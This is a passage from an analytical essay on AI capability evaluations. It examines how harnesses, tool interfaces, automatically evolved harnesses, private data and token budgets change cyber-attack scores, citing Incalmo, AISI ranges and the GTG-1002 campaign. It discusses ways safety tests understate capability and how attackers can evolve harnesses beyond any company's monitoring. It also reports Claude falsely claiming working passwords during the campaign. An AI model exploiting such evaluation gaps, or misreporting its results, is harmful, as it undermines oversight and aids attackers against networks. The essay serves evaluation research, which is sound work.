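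Much changed in the other forty or so. The old harness showed the model the last five results, each cut to 500 characters, and allowed ten actions. The new one kept the full history, with up to 3,500 characters per result, and allowed thirty actions. It imposed an output format that prevented malformed commands. It also added a planning step and a prompting method called ReAct, in which the model writes down a thought before each action. It included extra software, such as specialist packages for cryptography and file analysis. The best version, which used the stronger model o1-preview for planning, solved 81 of the 85 tasks, or 95%.

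Turtayev and colleagues then changed one component of that version at a time:

| Change to the best agent | Tasks solved (of 85) |
|---|---|
| None | 81 |
| GPT-4o plans instead of o1-preview | 79 |
| No extra software packages | 78 |
| No planning step | 78 |
| Commands time out after 10 seconds instead of 5 minutes | 78 |
| 10 turns instead of 30 | 77 |
| Original command format | 73 |
| GPT-4o-mini in place of GPT-4o | 71 |

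The extra packages accounted for three tasks, and the command format for eight. This design probably understates the effect of each component, because an agent that has lost one aid can often make up for it with another, and an agent near 100% has little room to show a difference. Turtayev and colleagues did not try the packages in the old harness. Even so, the result makes it harder to cite InterCode-CTF as evidence about specialist tools. An earlier team attributed its 72% score on the benchmark to a novel harness with interactive tools, but Palisade barred interactive tools and scored higher, though on fewer tasks.

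Two features of the study may have inflated the final score. Palisade improved the agent by reading logs of its failures and installing the packages it had tried to use, so the agent suits these tasks better than new ones. The models may also have seen some answers in training. To check, Turtayev and colleagues told an agent to submit answers without solving anything, and it got nine tasks right. Seven of those were probably easy, but the check did not settle whether the models had seen answers. They still think the improvement is real, and seeing answers in training cannot easily explain all of it, since GPT-4o had the same training when it scored 30%.

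### Incalmo

Incalmo, a toolkit from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic, is the strongest evidence that adding one specialist tool can let models pass a test they had failed. In the version that Anthropic described in 2025, researchers tested six language models on ten simulated networks of 25 to 50 machines. One network imitated the 2017 breach of the credit agency Equifax, and another imitated the attack on the Colonial Pipeline fuel network. The model had to enter the network, move between machines and reach a target such as a database. Without Incalmo, no model completed an attack, and the best result was a single file that Claude 3.5 Sonnet copied from one network. With Incalmo, models fully compromised five of the ten networks and partly compromised four more.

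With the Incalmo toolkit, the model picks the next step from a short menu of broad tasks, and conventional software that the researchers wrote beforehand carries it out. Incalmo also keeps a structured record of what the model has discovered, so the model can look up a fact instead of searching a long transcript.

Singer, Lucas and colleagues (2025), in *Incalmo*, later ran a larger comparison, using Claude Sonnet 4 in both setups. They tested it on 40 networks, with five trials on each and a limit of 75 minutes per trial. With Incalmo, the model succeeded on 37 networks. With a command line and a prompt that the team had written with an expert at a leading AI company, it succeeded on three. This baseline was the best of several existing systems that they had tried on ten of the networks.

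Success meant reaching at least one important machine or data set in at least one of five trials, which is a generous standard. Incalmo reached every important target on only nine of the 40 networks, but it succeeded in all five trials on 28, and the baseline did so on none.

Singer and colleagues limited each trial by time, not by token budget, and the token budget can affect results. On a different simulated attack with 32 steps, AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, found that models kept completing more steps as their token budgets rose, in some cases up to 100 million tokens. If the budget varies in a comparison of tools, gains from extra computing can therefore look like gains from a better tool. Extra computing is unlikely to explain the Incalmo result, because in the failed command-line runs that Singer and colleagues analysed, between 47% and 90% of the model's tasks had nothing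 to do with completing the attack. More tokens would mostly have gone to more such tasks.

The researchers also tested a version of Incalmo that replaced its broad tasks with 19 narrower actions but kept the structured record. These actions mirrored the library that Incalmo uses to carry out the broad tasks. Ten models tried this version on ten networks, and none succeeded on any. With the full toolkit, the same models succeeded on six to nine of the ten networks. Both versions had nearly the same underlying functions but presented them to the model differently.

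Two evaluators could write almost identical tool lists, and one could find no successes where the other found nine. The toolset T in S(T) therefore has to include the interface as well as the functions. A standard that names a tool without specifying how the model calls it does not determine the score, even on the day of the test.

The scores reflect the pre-written software as well as the model. When Singer and colleagues replaced all of the software with copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model failed on all three networks they tried. Smaller models with Incalmo also outdid larger ones without it. But Caldera, an established attack-simulation program with more than a thousand actions and no language model, failed on the ten networks where they tried it. In any case, the inability claim concerns what an attacker can do with the model, so it doesn't matter to that claim whether the model or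 the software supplied the missing skill.

The attacker in the template of Goemans and colleagues, a data analyst with a $1,000 budget, could also have used Incalmo. Singer and colleagues published the code, and a successful attack took 12 to 54 minutes and cost at most $15. It is less clear how far the result applies to real networks. The simulated networks had no active defenders and only known flaws, and Anthropic notes that the researchers built some of the tooling with these scenarios in mind. *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (2026), a survey of automated penetration testing, judges that networks of this kind are too small and too static to support general conclusions about large companies.

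By January 2026, Claude Sonnet 4.5 could succeed on "a minority of the networks" without the custom toolkit, according to an Anthropic announcement quoted in *AIs are Getting Better at Finding and Exploiting Internet Vulnerabilities* by the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026). It used only a command line on a system with standard open-source security software. It succeeded in two of five trials on the Equifax simulation, where it recognised the published flaw from memory and wrote working code to exploit it. Anthropic also reports that the model could make no meaningful progress without the toolkit on five of the nine networks in that round.

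Here the tools had become simpler and the model had improved. An earlier Claude had struggled to attack networks "at least without a little help", according to Anthropic's *Strategic warning for AI risk*. Anthropic's *Building AI for cyber defenders* (2025) reports that the company had deliberately worked on its models' security skills, and that Sonnet 4.5 matched or beat a larger model that was only two months old. Sonnet 4.5 now had some of the knowledge that Incalmo had supplied.

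Suppose a standards body had fixed a tool list early in 2025. If it had listed a command line and the usual open-source software, the six models would have failed on every network and been certified incapable, a wrong verdict for anyone who downloaded Incalmo. Adding Incalmo would have avoided this error but caused two others. The high scores would have overstated what the models could do on a real network, because part of the toolkit suited the test. They would also have suggested that a model without the toolkit was harmless, so that keeping Incalmo out of the wrong hands would contain the danger. Within a year, Sonnet 4.5 disproved this by succeeding on some of the networks without Incalmo.

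### Chemistry and biology

There is little evidence for chemistry and biology. A useful experiment would run one model on the same tasks with and without a particular specialist tool, such as a structure predictor, and change nothing else. The biology results on gpt-oss from Wallace and colleagues come fairly close, since browsing accounted for much of the improvement, but a browser is a general tool. Anthropic said afterwards that tool use partly explained its expert teams' low scores, but its published account reports no comparison that tests this.

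The cybersecurity figures cannot safely be applied to biology. With Naptime and Palisade's agent, the model could check an answer within seconds, learn why it had failed and try again. Many biological questions can be checked only by a laboratory experiment, which probably limits what software can add. But a protein model computes things that a language model cannot work out in text, and on a task that depends on them the effect could be larger than in any of the cybersecurity cases. Without experiments that measure the effect, any value an evaluator gives for g in biology is a guess.

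### Which results reach print

All these jumps come from teams that had a success to announce. A team that spends five weeks on a new harness and gains two points has little reason to write it up, and a journalist has less reason to mention it. Published null results tend to appear in papers whose titles announce a success. For example, Turtayev and colleagues report that an elaborate method for exploring several lines of attack at once did no better than their simpler agent.

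Reading only about successes can make the gain from a new harness seem much larger than the average gain. Suppose that twenty teams each try a new harness, and that three gain 60 points and the other seventeen gain nothing. The average gain is nine points, and the chance of a 60-point gain is 15%. Someone who reads only about the three successes would expect a gain of 60 points every time.

The baselines are selected too, and some were weak. CyberSecEval 2 had forbidden the model to reason, and the first InterCode-CTF harness cut off most of what the model needed to read. An evaluator who had done state-of-the-art elicitation, as Goemans and colleagues define it, would already have fixed both problems. Some coding tests from 2026 also show only small differences between good harnesses. This objection applies less to the Incalmo comparison, because its baseline was already the best of several.

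Attackers keep some harnesses private, so the published record probably misses some of the largest gains from new tools, even though it probably exaggerates the typical gain.

These biases matter most for a claim that includes a probability, such as the 10% in the invented example, because a collection of successes cannot show how often a change of tools raises the score. Developers could measure that frequency, because they revise their harnesses many times while they test a model. They would have to log the score before and after every change and publish all the results, including those for changes that made no difference.

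## Tools that are released, evolved or privately built after the test

Even a complete log of harness changes covers only the tools that existed while the evaluators were working. Afterwards, people publish new tools, programs rewrite harnesses automatically, and attackers build tools in private. How much these later tools weaken an inability claim depends on where they come from and who the attacker is.

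### The public supply

An AI-native tool is designed for a model to operate instead of a person. For example, a decompiler made for people has windows and buttons, while an AI-native decompiler gives the model named functions with a written description of each, and returns plain text. The main standard for such tools is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which dates from November 2024. Under MCP, a small program called a server offers one or more tools to any model that supports the protocol.

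Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, a study from the UK AI Security Institute, searched GitHub and a directory called Smithery for public MCP servers and found 73,338 candidates. Removing duplicates, servers that no user had starred, and entries that were not really servers left 19,388. The number of tools on these servers grew from about 4,900 in January 2025 to 177,436 in February 2026, doubling about every two and a half months. Monthly downloads rose from about 80,000 to 14 million over the same period.

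The growth looks faster than it was because MCP was only two months old at the start. Most of the tools are unrelated to dangerous tasks. Two-thirds serve software development and other computing work, and many are adapters for programs already in use. One server in the data connects models to Ghidra, a free decompiler. An evaluator who listed Ghidra in 2024 already had the function and lacked only the adapter. Even so, the Incalmo experiments showed that the interface alone can matter a lot.

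Stein calls the count a lower bound because companies and individuals build tools that they never publish. Official releases can also lag behind unofficial ones. Somebody published an unofficial Google Calendar connector in December 2024, but Anthropic didn't add its own to its chatbot until April 2025, and OpenAI didn't until August. An evaluator who listed only official tools would have been four to eight months behind. The same delay could occur with a security tool.

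Models now help write much of this software. The share of new servers with traces of AI assistance in their first month rose from 6% in January 2025 to 62% in February 2026. Stein's method detects only clearly labelled traces, so the true share is probably higher. Programmers' time therefore limits the supply of new tools less than it did, and will do so even less if models routinely write their own tools during a task.

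A list of every public tool in January 2025 would have included less than 3% of those available in February 2026. This is a decisive objection to a list that nobody updates, at least if the inability claim covers that whole period, but a weaker one to a maintained list, because the evaluator can see a public tool on the day it appears. Stein counted tools and downloads but did not measure whether any tool raised a test score, and most would probably make no difference to a CTF task. The difficulty is finding the few that would. Stein used Claude to sort the tools by type of work, and human checkers agreed with 78% of its labels. An evaluator could make a first selection in the same way, but might miss a useful tool with a poor description.

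### Programs that rewrite the harness

Palisade's researchers improved their CTF agent by reading logs of its failures and changing the harness themselves. A program can now do this. One model, the solver, attempts a batch of tasks. A second model, the evolver, reads the transcripts, looks for recurring failures and edits the harness. The program then reruns the tasks, keeps the edited harness if the score has risen, and starts another round. The solver's weights never change. The process can start months after the solver's safety test and produce tools that the test did not include.

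Xu, Wen and Li (2026), in *Adapting the Interface, Not the Model*, built a system of this kind called LIFE-HARNESS. The solver was Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model, and the evolver was GPT-5.5. The evolver could rewrite the tool descriptions, add short instructions drawn from earlier runs, check the solver's commands before they ran, or interrupt the solver when it was repeating itself. A new version of the harness had to pass mechanical checks and then beat the current one on the same batch of up to 50 tasks. After six rounds, they froze the harness and tested it on tasks the evolver had not seen.

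They did this in three simulated customer-service desks and four other environments, including a text-based household game, an online shop and a database. The small model's average success rate rose from 36% to 71% in the customer-service environments and from 28% to 60% in the other four. The researchers then gave the same harnesses, unchanged, to 17 other open models. Across all 18 models, success rates rose in 116 of the 126 combinations of model and environment. Including an eighth environment, in which the model operates several apps, they rose in 132 of 144.

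For an inability claim, it matters more that these harnesses can be reused than how much they raise scores. An attacker could evolve a harness with a free model on a private computer, where no AI company can monitor the work, and then attach it to a stronger model. *Living-Harness Is an Interactive-Agent Evolver* (2026) reports a similar transfer between models. A harness evolved with GPT-5.2 and then frozen raised every reported score of four models from other companies. On one set of tasks, three of those models went from zero to between 43 and 45.

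The strongest models gained less from the harnesses that Xu and colleagues had evolved on the small model. GPT-5.5 improved by 2.8 percentage points on average, Claude Opus 4.8 by 4.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro by 3.4. On the retail customer-service tasks, however, Opus gained about 12 points and Gemini 12.5, while GPT-5.5 gained nothing. An evaluator who used a model's average gain as the bound, g, would have set it seven to nine points too low for Opus and Gemini on those tasks.

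None of these environments tests hacking, but *Adaptive Auto-Harness* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) did include CTF tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempted them in chronological order while Claude Opus 4.6 revised the harness. Sonnet solved 37.2% of the tasks on the first attempt with the original harness and 50.2% with the evolving one. On a suite of forty tasks, a gain of 13 points is about five more tasks, which would take the model in the invented example from four to nine, still short of the threshold of fifteen.

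Rewriting the harness sometimes lowered performance. One of the other methods the team adapted scored 29.5% on the CTF tasks, below the original harness. The harness accumulated more instructions in all 16 runs the team traced over time, but in four of them Sonnet did worse overall than with no rewriting.

Liu and colleagues also found that no single version of the harness suited all the tasks. They kept several versions, and choosing the best one for each CTF task in hindsight beat using one fixed version throughout by 37.5 points. This figure overstates what a user could achieve, because nobody knows the best version in advance and some of the successes were probably lucky. An automatic selector beat the fixed version on the CTF tasks but did worse on a set of forecasting questions. An attacker with one target, however, can try each version in turn if failed attempts do not raise an alarm,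 and needs only one to work. *HarnessX* (2026) describes a system that similarly keeps both versions when a change helps some tasks and hurts others.

An evaluator who measures S(T) with the same toolset for every task may therefore understate the danger. A safer rule would count a task as solved if the model solves it with any version of the harness, as long as the experts and novices who set the threshold get as many attempts as the model.

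Liu and colleagues compared a frozen harness with one that kept changing in two of their three sets of tasks. The frozen harness fell further behind as new tasks differed more from those before the freeze. This is evidence against fixed lists, but it also means an attacker's private harness goes out of date unless somebody maintains it. The team recorded only one run of each method, so another run might give different margins.

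### How much the strongest models gain

Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026) give the best reason to doubt that automatic rewriting will overturn many inability claims. In *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit*, they separated a model's skill at improving a harness from its ability to benefit from an improved one. Several of them also worked on *Adaptive Auto-Harness*. The table shows each solver's success rate with the original harness and its largest gain with any of three evolvers.

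| Solver | Mixed skills | Gain | Tool use | Gain | Coding | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 25.6% | 5.8 | 61.0% | 3.6 | 74.2% | 2.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 24.4% | 3.5 | 54.0% | 3.2 | 73.2% | 2.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5.8% | 15.1 | 42.4% | 3.6 | 66.0% | 2.4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.0% | 7.0 | 28.0% | 7.0 | 26.2% | 15.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 4.7% | 1.1 | 25.0% | 4.3 | 20.7% | 19.3 |
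| Qwen3-32B | 0.0% | 5.8 | 3.6% | 1.0 | 3.6% | 4.4 |

Models of middling ability usually gained most. The weakest often failed to open the new instructions, or opened them and then stopped following them. On the mixed-skills test, Qwen3-32B loaded any of the instructions in only 25% of its runs, against about 96% for Opus. Lin and colleagues suggest that the strongest models gained little because they already solved most of the tasks. That fits the coding test, but on the mixed-skills test Opus started at 25.6% and still gained less than six points. Inability claims usually concern a strong model with a low score on a particular test, and Opus was in a similar position there, so the result gives some support for a small g.

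However, Lin and colleagues kept the tool interfaces fixed. On two of the tests, the evolver could change only a library of written procedures, and on the third it could also change prompts and memories. They did not test the effect of adding a new tool or redesigning an old one, and the Incalmo result depended on such a redesign. Sonnet 4.6 gained about three points in this study and 13 on the CTF tasks of Liu and colleagues, whose evolver could also edit tools. The tasks and methods also differed, so the comparison cannot show that editing tools caused the larger gain.

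In the same study, the choice of model to rewrite the harness made little difference. The best and worst of the seven evolvers were at most 3.1 points apart on any test, and Qwen3.5-9B, another small open model, wrote updates about as useful as those of Opus. An attacker therefore needs a leading model only to run a harness, not to improve it.

Some abilities may be out of reach of any harness. In *Hierarchical Self-Improvement*, Zhou (2026) had a single model with fixed weights play text-based games and rewrite its own harness. The model gained 15 to 39 points on four games of moderate difficulty and nothing on the dungeon game NetHack. Zhou attributes the NetHack result partly to the model's limited ability and partly to scores that gave too little information about which changes were helping. The cause matters for an inability claim because a better harness will not help if the model lacks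 the ability, but a person who understands the game might still find one that works if the scores were the problem. Zhou also cites a study in which automatic rewriting overfitted to its practice tasks and did no better than using more computing power on each attempt.

*Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026) sets out to test the hypothesis that rewriting a harness fixes failures of process but not failures of content, which require training. An attacker who has the weights can do both. In *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model* (2026), researchers trained a model inside an automatically built harness with seven extra tools. This approach beat a standard training method by 2.4 to 6.6 points on three coding tests.

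### GTG-1002 and its ordinary tools

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) is one of the few detailed accounts of an attacker's own tools. The company detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

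According to Anthropic, the group mostly used standard security software, including open-source network scanners and password crackers. The group had also written its own framework, which divided the work into small tasks, tracked progress across sessions and connected Claude to the tools through MCP servers. Anthropic describes this custom work as "focused on integration rather than novel capabilities".

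If the novelty lay in the connecting software, a list of tool names is misleading. An evaluator in 2025 could have listed every category of tool that Anthropic mentions and still left out the framework that made them useful to Claude. Like Incalmo, that framework kept an organised record of the attack outside the model's transcript. A standard that aims to cover such an attacker would therefore have to specify what the harness stores, as well as how the model calls each tool.

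Writing software that connects tools also requires no secret knowledge. A competent evaluation team can build its own framework around the same public tools, and may well build a better one. Evaluators can therefore reasonably aim for dominance over attackers who rely on ordinary tools. GTG-1002 is stronger evidence that evaluators need good harnesses than that states have tools evaluators cannot obtain or build.

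Anthropic's account covers only what the group did with Claude, so it would not include private tools that the group ran elsewhere. A state might also keep its best software away from an American company's servers and save it for harder targets. Anthropic does not compare the group's framework with the harness in its own safety tests, so the campaign does not show that a test missed something. Claude also sometimes claimed to have passwords that did not work, and the operators had to check its results. The evidence dates from autumn 2025, and attackers' methods have probably changed since then.

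### Private data

The toolset T can include data as well as software, because a model can search a database just as it can run a program. An attacker may have data that an evaluator cannot buy, download or write, such as a collection of software flaws unknown to the software's makers. With such a collection, the model can skip the search for a flaw, which may be the hardest part of the attack.

Evaluators can imitate the advantage of a private list of software flaws without having the list, by planting a new flaw in a test program and telling the model where it is. If the model can exploit the flaw, they have to limit the inability claim to attackers who lack such a list. They can also put passwords in a simulated network for the model to find. This matters because Claude took login details from the victims of GTG-1002 and used them in later steps, and no evaluator could have had those details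 in advance.

Training data is harder to imitate. A model that a state has fine-tuned on its own attack records might learn methods it could use against other flaws, and handing the model one planted flaw does not test for this.

In biology, the private data might be unpublished results from years of experiments, including the failures. Evaluators could reproduce these results only by doing the experiments themselves. They can give a model data from a laboratory experiment, as OpenAI did in one of its tests of Astra. That shows how well the model uses one dataset, but an attacker's dataset might be larger or answer a more dangerous question. Government evaluators may have access to their own state's secrets, but not to a rival's. No published measurement shows how far such private data would raise a score, so evaluators have no evidence for a value of g that would cover the increase.

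### Can an evaluator keep the list ahead of attackers?

An evaluator might reply that a company with a full-time team can add new tools to the list every month, and that few attackers could build anything better in that time. The team can also run an evolver against its own tests, which takes relatively few tokens. Xu and colleagues used between 11 and 43 million tokens on evolution in each of the seven environments, less than the 100 million that AISI allowed for some single attempts at its simulated attack.

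This reply largely succeeds against an amateur who relies on public tools, provided that the evaluator selects tools carefully instead of adding every new one. In *EVOHARNESSBENCH*, Ke, Patil and colleagues (2026) tested agents on office and software tasks while the set of tools around them grew. Performance on earlier tasks fell by 12.1%, even though the tools each task needed remained available. A list that only grows could therefore make a model look less dangerous than it is, so the evaluator has to remove tools as well as add them.

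Automatic rewriting also helps the evaluator test a maintained list. If the score stops rising after several rounds, that is some evidence that the harness is near the best the method can achieve. *Training Agents to Evolve with Their Harness* (2026) describes one company's system for digital sales presenters, in which results peaked in the second of four rounds. The developers stopped there because the later rules made the system worse. However, a plateau shows the limit of only one method, and a new type of tool could still raise the score. Methods are also changing quickly. *Learning from Research* (2026) describes a program that uses published research to change a harness, which could shorten the time between an idea's publication and its use.

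As with the thousand novices, however, the evaluator is competing against the best harness built by any attacker the claim covers. A company also sells several models at once, and a new tool may help an old model that the team has stopped testing.

A well-resourced state can secretly build tools as fast as the evaluator and keep a successful harness for years. The evaluator cannot add that harness to the list. A strong team might build one as good, but it could not reproduce the state's private data. An evaluator who updated the list every day would still not know what the model could do with that data.

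## Combinations of tools and the compute to search them

Even if an evaluator obtained every tool an attacker has, including private data, and put them all on the list, the test could still miss an attack, because attacks usually require using several tools in a particular order. For example, a decompiler might show that a program derives its passwords from a weak formula, a Python script could then reproduce the formula, and a network client could log in with the result. A model with all three tools would fail to log in if it never combined them this way.

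### How many combinations there are

A list of 40 tools has 2^40 subsets, about 1.1 trillion. If a tool may appear more than once, there are 40^5 ordered chains of five calls, about 102 million. Testing each chain for one minute would take 195 years. A forty-first tool would double the number of subsets and add 13 million chains. The true number of chains is far larger because two calls to the same tool can differ; a call to a Python interpreter, for instance, can contain any program.

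Evaluators give the model all forty tools at once and let it choose which to use, rather than testing combinations one at a time. So these numbers don't necessarily mean that an evaluator can test only a tiny fraction of what the model could do with its tools.

Most of the combinations are also useless. Running a password cracker before finding any encrypted passwords achieves nothing, and a model that understands the tools won't try it. If the model narrows its options to three calls after each result, it has 3^5, or 243, chains of five calls to explore instead of 102 million. With ten options, it would have 100,000. A model with better judgement can therefore search further with the same compute.

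In a real search described by AISI, a frontier model found an attack that let an ordinary user of a shared computing system reach other users' data. The attack chained five independent steps, and finding it cost less than £150 in tokens. AISI's engineers could follow it but thought it unintuitive, and doubted that a routine review would have found it. Even at a penny per chain, trying 102 million chains would have cost about £1 million.

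The result depends on how far the search gets before the token budget runs out. The model uses that budget to reason, call tools, read their output and backtrack from dead ends.

### AISI's tests with larger budgets

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026) reports results from AISI and the security firm Irregular, which each ran some of their private cybersecurity tests on models released through November 2025. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and its harness had a compaction tool that let the model keep track of a long history within its limited working memory. Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. They found that recent models could make good use of 10 to 50 times the usual token budget.

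Raising the budget from 10 to 50 million tokens let models solve an additional 8% or so of AISI's tasks. On the invented suite of forty tasks, that would be about three more tasks, too few to reach the threshold.

Success rates rose roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. AISI illustrates the danger with a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and might reach 30% at 50 million. The gain per doubling is:

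(30 − 5) / log2(50 / 2) = 25 / 4.64 ≈ 5.4 percentage points

In the invented test, the model solved 10% of the tasks and the threshold was 37.5%. If the evaluator had allowed 2 million tokens per attempt and the same slope applied, the model would reach the threshold with the same twelve tools after 5.1 doublings, at about 70 million tokens.

The same slope also limits what an attacker can gain. A model 50 points below the threshold would need more than 600 times the budget, so an evaluator can also express a safety margin in compute. But in AISI's tests, an attempt with the 50-million limit cost only about $10 on average and always less than $60, so the data analyst with $1,000 could afford roughly a hundred attempts.

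The effect is larger on long attacks. AISI's 32-step range, The Last Ones, simulates a corporate network in which the model has to steal login details, move between machines, reverse-engineer software and copy data from a protected database. The model works with Kali Linux, a version of Linux that comes with security software, and some additional specialist tools. In *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, AISI compared seven models, released between August 2024 and February 2026, on this range and on a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. With 10 million tokens, average progress on the 32-step range rose from 1.7 steps for GPT-4o to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6.

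Raising the budget from 10 to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, and AISI saw no plateau. The 59% is probably a relative gain, since applying it to Opus 4.6's 9.8 steps gives about 15.6, close to the average of 16 that AISI later reported for that model. The larger budget required no technical skill from the person running the model, so an attacker who could never have written Incalmo can pay for more tokens instead. On the industrial system, however, the newest models still averaged only 1.2 to 1.4 of the seven steps.

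In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported the first complete attack on the 32-step range. Anthropic's Mythos Preview finished in three of ten attempts, and a newer version later finished in six of ten. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reported that no model finished the range with a budget under 30 million tokens. An evaluator with the same tools and a 10-million-token limit would have reported that no model could complete the attack.

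The institute also found, across 78 CTF tasks and 211 software tasks, that the fewest tokens used in a successful run rose with the time the task would take a skilled person. Tasks that take a person a minute need thousands of tokens, and tasks that take an hour need millions. A fixed budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and these are often the ones that matter most in an inability claim. AISI estimates that with 2.5 million tokens, the best current models can complete cybersecurity tasks that take a person about two hours, with 80% reliability. With 50 million tokens, the estimate is 14 hours.

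AISI still uses the 2.5-million limit to track progress because it makes results from different years comparable. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* acknowledges that this understates what the models can do. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt with the limit, and all six on every attempt without it. The limit is reasonable for measuring a trend, but an inability claim based on the same scores would rely on figures that AISI had deliberately kept low.

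### Where more tokens bring little

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) extended AISI's work to other fields in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. They ran six models on five benchmarks with the same simple harness and made five attempts per task, with and without feedback on whether an answer was correct. The table compares the usual budget for each benchmark with the larger one they allowed. The last column is the average gain divided by the number of doublings between the two budgets.

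| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) | Gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.03 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| TerminalBench (command line) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 2.8 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 3.5 |
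| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 1.9 |

McFadyen and colleagues describe the gains on both software benchmarks as small. But the budget on TerminalBench rose by only about a third, and the gain per doubling of the budget was close to the gain on FrontierMath. The FrontierMath figure came from only twelve tasks and varied greatly between models.

HealthBench is the clearest exception. All six models stopped improving within the usual budget, but they had no tools, so the benchmark offers limited evidence about tests with tools. At least 99.5% of runs ended because the model kept repeating its answer, which left most of the extra budget unused. A lack of tools cannot be the whole explanation, because the models had none on Humanity's Last Exam either and still gained twelve points. McFadyen and colleagues suggest that the HealthBench models may have lacked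 the knowledge, that the automatic judge may have been unable to detect further improvement, or that the harness may have suited the task badly. If a model fails a biology test because it lacks the knowledge, a larger budget would probably not help it much, and the inability claim would be less vulnerable to extra compute than a similar claim about hacking.

AISI suspects that extra compute helps most when the agent can check its own work. One possible reason is that checking each step shrinks the search. A 32-step attack with three plausible choices at each step has 3^32 possible chains, about 1.9 quadrillion. A model that learns only at the end whether its choices worked may have to search them all, but one that learns after each step needs at most 3 × 32 = 96 tries. On a simulated network, the model finds out in seconds whether a stolen password opens the next machine.

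A small experiment in *Interaction Scaling* (2026) fits this explanation. Claude Sonnet 4 attempted 15 hard coding tasks with budgets of 1,000 and 5,000 tokens. Its success rate was about 80% at both budgets when it made several independent attempts and kept the best, but rose from 58% to 93% with the larger budget when it could revise its code after seeing the result. Feedback therefore helped little until the model had enough tokens to act on it.

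Useful feedback has to come from the real target, or something close to it. In *MLS-Bench* (2026), two methods that repeatedly optimised a solution against a visible score kept or improved that score but did worse in hidden settings. An attacker who rehearses against an inaccurate copy of a network could have the same problem.

A larger budget doesn't always improve results in security work. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that success on Cybench, a collection of capture-the-flag (CTF) tasks, rose unevenly with spending. On BOTS v1, an exercise in defending against attacks, extra money and tool calls brought no meaningful improvement.

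Even on the 32-step range, two of the five models that McFadyen and colleagues analysed did plateau. They counted a model as having plateaued if, at the largest budget, its score was rising by less than one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens. Claude Sonnet 4.5 levelled off at a low score, probably because it lacked the ability, and Mythos Preview levelled off at a high one. On the 71 CTF tasks, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens.

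A flat curve is good evidence for an inability claim only if the budget was large enough for the task. In *Gym-Anything* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash attempted long tasks in ordinary software. It passed 2.0% of them with 50 steps, 2.5% with 100, 6.5% with about 200, and 11.5% with about 1,300. Most of the tasks probably could not be finished in under 100 steps, so an evaluator who stopped there could have wrongly concluded that the pass rate had leveled off.

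### What a test has to state

AISI says it cannot precisely separate the harness's contribution from the model's. Its compaction tool is one example, because a model that lost track of its history might waste most of a 50-million-token budget. AISI found that newer models gained more than older ones with the same type of harness, which suggests that the model matters too. In *AnalogLayoutWorld* (2026), a test of circuit layout, GPT-6 Astra scored 0.75 with 11.2 million tokens per task, while the open model GLM-5.3 scored 0.48 with 34.5 million.

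Results on Zero Energy, AISI's newer and harder range, show that both the model and the token budget matter. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra compromised the network in all 12 of its runs, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) puts the median GPT-6.2 Astra run at 73.1 million tokens, costing $168. A limit of 50 million tokens, generous by early 2026 standards, would have cut off at least half of its successful runs. The range had no human defenders, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended, so a real network could require more tokens.

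A budget can also make one toolset look better than another. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared two harnesses on a revised version of TerminalBench. Under the normal time limit, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher with Codex, OpenAI's own harness, than with the simpler Terminus-2. With 32 times the normal limit, most of that gap disappeared, and the gap for the smaller GPT-5.4 mini shrank from 30 points to five. Most of Codex's advantage was therefore speed. An evaluator who estimates g, the gain from better tools, under a tight limit may overestimate how much those tools would help a patient attacker. Even with the extra time, some smaller models left many tasks unsolved.

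An evaluator can use the same total number of tokens for one long attempt or several short ones, and the choice can change the result. McFadyen and colleagues compared one attempt with ten shorter attempts that shared the same total. The ten attempts did much better on Humanity's Last Exam, but on FrontierMath the three newest models did worse with ten than with one. A test therefore has to state the token limit per attempt, the number of attempts, and whether the model learns that an answer was wrong. Of the 61 sources that McFadyen and colleagues checked for their five benchmarks, including company reports and leaderboards, 42 gave no token budget at all.

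The score S(T) in the inability claim assumes a sufficient budget, but an evaluator with the list L and a budget B measures only S(L, B). The dominance premise, that no toolset within reach beats the list, may also be true at one budget and false at another. The relevant budget is what the attacker could afford at any time while the claim is in force, which grows as tokens become cheaper. A tool list without a stated budget does not define a test, because two evaluators could follow it exactly and get scores of 5% and 30% from the same model by using different budgets.

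## Whether a command line that lets the model write its own tools completes the list

An evaluator could answer much of the argument so far with a list of one tool, a command line, which lets a model run any program on its computer. If the computer also has a compiler and an internet connection, the model can write or install whatever else it needs. The list therefore seems complete even if tools keep changing, because the model can make any tool it lacks.

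### The closure argument

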